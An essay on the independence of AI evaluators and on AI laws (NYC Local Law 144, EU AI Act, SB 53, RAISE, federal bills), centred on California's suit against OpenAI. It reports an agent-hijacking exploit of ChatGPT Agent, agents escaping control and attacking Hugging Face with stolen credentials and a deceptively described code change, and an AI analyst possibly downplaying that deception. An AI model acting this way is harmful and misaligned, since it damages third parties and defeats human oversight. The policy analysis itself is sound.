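In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws seemed useless at first because other protections blocked attacks that relied on them. CAISI then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws and describes the fixes as a benefit of the partnership. This account is OpenAI's own, but the company had little reason to invent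 the flaws.

Testing under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 is also voluntary. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to do most AI audits themselves. They also argue that relying on private auditors avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

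### How far evaluators resemble client-paid inspectors

AI developers choose their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors before the trial. Fees are a smaller problem for AI evaluators, at least for METR, but dependence on access can have a similar effect. An evaluator that specialises in frontier AI needs to see unreleased models to do its best work, and a developer can end an agreement or decline to renew it. The evaluator may therefore hesitate to criticise the developer harshly, even when no money is at stake.

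Evaluators also have less reason to be lenient than a New York garage, because they mostly publish findings instead of selling pass certificates. That could change if developers need an outside auditor only to meet a formal requirement, and OpenAI already says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

Nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' work, although such repeat checks were an important part of the reform in Gujarat. OpenAI's four evaluators are mostly studying different questions, so they are unlikely to catch one another's mistakes.

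The small number of developers makes financial independence difficult for auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House Accord would get at least a sixth of its fees from one of them. It could stay below the limit by taking other clients, but it would have fewer people working on frontier AI.

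Evaluation teams are much smaller than the systems they examine. Three people investigated the behaviour of about 1,200 agents, and the AI models they used for the analysis would have cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. Greenblatt said the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

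In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI model analysing the incident did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI model review the case, it suggested that the first model might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no specific evidence that either model had deliberately played down the deception.

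## AI laws that require disclosure, audits or tests

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor for some of the AI tools they use to choose staff. Employers must repeat the audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants that software will assess them. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it has a longer record than any law on frontier AI.

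Under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low ratio, but publishing it may prompt a lawsuit under other laws.

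*Null Compliance* reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and job applicants have no way to check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because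 outsiders cannot count the employers that should comply but don't.

Applicants can infer very little from the fact that an employer publishes no audit, because the employer may not use any tools that require one. The full disclosure principle would otherwise imply that applicants should suspect the worst.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Doing so can be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

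An audit may reveal little even if the employer publishes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their tools from a software company, and usually neither the employers nor their auditors can see the tools' training data.

### A regulator that rarely looked

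By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits under New York City's law on AI hiring tools, and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the comptroller's audit of New York City's AI hiring law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The officials had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the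 right department.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comptroller's count doesn't cover employers that published none. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because the regulator waits for complaints and does not receive most of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

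New York City may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans for 71 more staff, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. These specialists should be able to read a bias audit properly, but employers will still decide whether they need one.

The law has had some effect. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) collected 116 public audits, many more than the students had found. Some employers have stopped using the tools, and one told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it uses them everywhere except for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools helps applicants only if human recruiters are fairer than the software, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

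### Laws for frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that offer them in the EU must document how the models work, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026.

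A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet the Act's requirements. Developers that sign it have a recognised way to show compliance, and those that refuse must find their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. For the riskiest models, the code generally calls for an outside evaluation, with exceptions such as when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. This is a little like deemed status for American hospitals, because following a voluntary standard helps to satisfy a compulsory one.

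California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

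SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding but lets the developer choose what to promise. A developer that commits in its framework to stop training under certain conditions must do so unless it changes the framework, which it may do if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law therefore does not prevent changes like Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be closer to California's SB 53 and imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

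| Law | Main duty | Outside check required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Publish a bias audit | Yearly audit by an auditor the employer hires | $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Test models and reduce serious risks | None by the Act itself, though the code generally expects one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
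| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Their value will depend especially on who chooses the auditor and whether anybody repeats the auditor's work, both of which mattered in other industries. German companies that had to buy an audit often chose a cheap one, and a developer that wants only to comply could do the same.

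### Private regulators with a public licence

Bova and colleagues modelled regulatory markets in which licensed private bodies compete to check AI companies. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted these bodies to write the detailed rules as well. The government would withdraw a body's licence if its clients failed to meet the government's goals.

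This could combine a compulsory goal with methods that change as fast as the technology. But, as in Bova and colleagues' model, it works only if the government can tell when a private regulator has been lenient. That is feasible for frequent harms, such as fraud by chatbots, but much harder for a catastrophe that should never happen, because a lenient regulator's clients may have a perfect record until the first disaster.

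California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. The state would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose model was certified would gain some protection from lawsuits if the model caused harm.

Legal protection is most valuable to the developers most likely to face lawsuits, so it gives risky developers a reason to improve if certifiers are strict. If certifiers are lenient, victims lose part of their claim and get no extra safety. Mexico's scheme, which delays inspections for certified factories, has the same weakness.

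Another Californian bill from 2025, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. A register does not require anyone to commission an audit, but it would be more useful if audits were mandatory, because the state could then remove auditors who approved whatever their clients showed them.

### The first accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not keeping its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). Nolan reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

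Before SB 53, the same complaint would mainly have threatened OpenAI's reputation. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own standards, because the vaguer a commitment is, the harder it is to prove the company broke it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims: that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on laws much older than frontier AI, not on SB 53.

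SB 53's definitions may help explain that choice. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A court might still find that OpenAI had broken its own framework, but the nuisance claim does not depend on the wording of a company document.

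Bonta says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also describes access to non-public data on Australian government websites. The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, not from a count of attacks confirmed by investigators.

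OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe up to $200,000 each, which is trivial for a company its size. The court could count many more violations, for example if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. The other remedies matter more because they go beyond fines. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up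 any profits from the risky ones.

California had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state's AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued, but only after an attack that made headlines around the world.

Other states also use general laws. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California filed its case. The Florida Attorney General's complaint seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable as well. General laws against deception and nuisance don't rely on a computing threshold that can become outdated, but prosecutors have mostly used them after something has gone wrong.

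### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

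The bill's two main authors, Trahan and Obernolte, now disagree about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people better than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had published a summary but no bill text.

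A second proposal, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. This mandatory testing would replace the voluntary testing under the June executive order.

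The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a developer $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover such an attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others.

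The three bills differ in how well they would have dealt with July's events.

| Bill | Main power | Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Possibly, because its emergency orders can cover internal use |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | Mostly not, because the main model was internal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a system | Probably not, because the attack began in a test |

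None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators will be four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

### Do rules become outdated too quickly?

Critics of mandates say legislatures cannot keep up with AI, and the legislative texts provide some evidence for this. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud computing prices. If those prices halved, a training run that costs $180 million today would cost $90 million and fall outside the law, although the model would be no less dangerous. SB 53's definition of a critical incident was not written with a case like 700 agents attacking another company without injuring anyone in mind.

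A broad duty stays useful longer than a numerical threshold but is easier to evade, as New York's employers showed. Evasion should be less of a problem for frontier AI, because a regulator can easily identify the main developers, whereas nobody knows how many New York employers rely on hiring software. A law can also set the duty and leave the details to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU does with its code of practice.

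### Can a regulator know enough?

The comptroller's staff found at least 16 potential problems that New York City's officials had missed in the same audits. Both teams worked for the government, so the difference suggests that effort and method mattered as well as expertise. But frontier models are much harder to judge than a table of impact ratios, and a regulator may depend on the developer for most of what it knows about them.

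Legal power to demand information does not guarantee access to it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing another outlet, quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has settled the dispute.

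The NSA has specialists and security clearances that private evaluators lack. But the bill would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review on time. This protects developers from indefinite delay, and it also means an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

### New companies and foreign rivals

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a big one. The cheapest kind of frontier audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, by Brundage and colleagues' loose estimate. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million, but 10% to 20% for a start-up with revenue of $3 million. SB 53 avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say their bill does the same. The burden on small companies is a stronger objection to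 Local Law 144, which has no exemption for small employers that use the tools it covers.

Exempting small companies is also risky, because a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model before it earned $500 million a year. A threshold based on research spending would cover it sooner, and the FRONTIER Act bases its coverage on research and development investment.

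The EU's law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so European companies are not the only ones that must comply. But American and European laws can do little about a model that a company trains and uses entirely in another country.

How much a law helps foreign competitors depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework hardly slows a developer down. The NSA review could delay a release by 60 days, plus the time needed to act on its recommendations, and a foreign competitor could use that time to catch up, though it would face the same review if it wanted to sell its model in the United States. A limit on the speed of research would help foreign competitors more, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one.

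### State law and a national standard

A single national law would spare developers from meeting several sets of requirements. Auditors are already scarce, and if 50 states each demanded their own audit, companies might spend more on paperwork than on safety. The White House's March 2026 framework called for a national standard that would stop states from regulating AI development, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

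So far, though, the states have acted while Congress has debated. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act might stop Illinois from starting its audits in 2028. That would do little harm if the federal audits were at least as good, but if Congress passed a weak law and never updated it, no state could fill the gap. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general, including California's and several from strongly Republican states, signed a letter opposing federal override of state laws.

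Trahan's version would set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. Developers would still face differences between states, but only where a state chose stricter rules. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the Kill Switch Act, is drafting a similar testing and audit bill.

### Why developers ask for regulation

Some developers have asked for rules that would bind them. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, arguing that without it, developers could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete.

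Like the careful tiler, such a developer may want protection from being undercut, but it might also support the law because it hurts competitors. Suppose one developer already spends $60 million a year on safety tests and its rival spends $10 million. A law that requires $50 million of testing a year costs the first developer nothing extra and its rival another $40 million. The first developer gains whether it cares about safety or only about raising its rival's costs, so its support is weak evidence of its motives.

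A law's design helps predict its effects. A licence like the one Altman suggested could keep newcomers out, as Leland feared would happen when professions control entry. SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping them out because its heaviest duties apply only to companies that have grown large. It is more likely to burden a large competitor whose safety practices are weak, which the public may well want if the required work finds dangers.

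Developers also tend to prefer mandates that match what they already do. By May 2025, Altman was warning senators against requiring government approval before a release. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI sued that December to block a separate Californian law that makes developers disclose their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Revealing training data could help rivals, so a company may resist that rule without opposing safety rules in general.

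Developers' positions on state law may help to distinguish their motives. A developer that mainly fears being undercut should be content with Trahan's federal minimum, which would bind its American rivals in every state. One that insists on overriding stricter state laws may sincerely object to following many different rules, or it may want a national law because it expects that law to be weaker.
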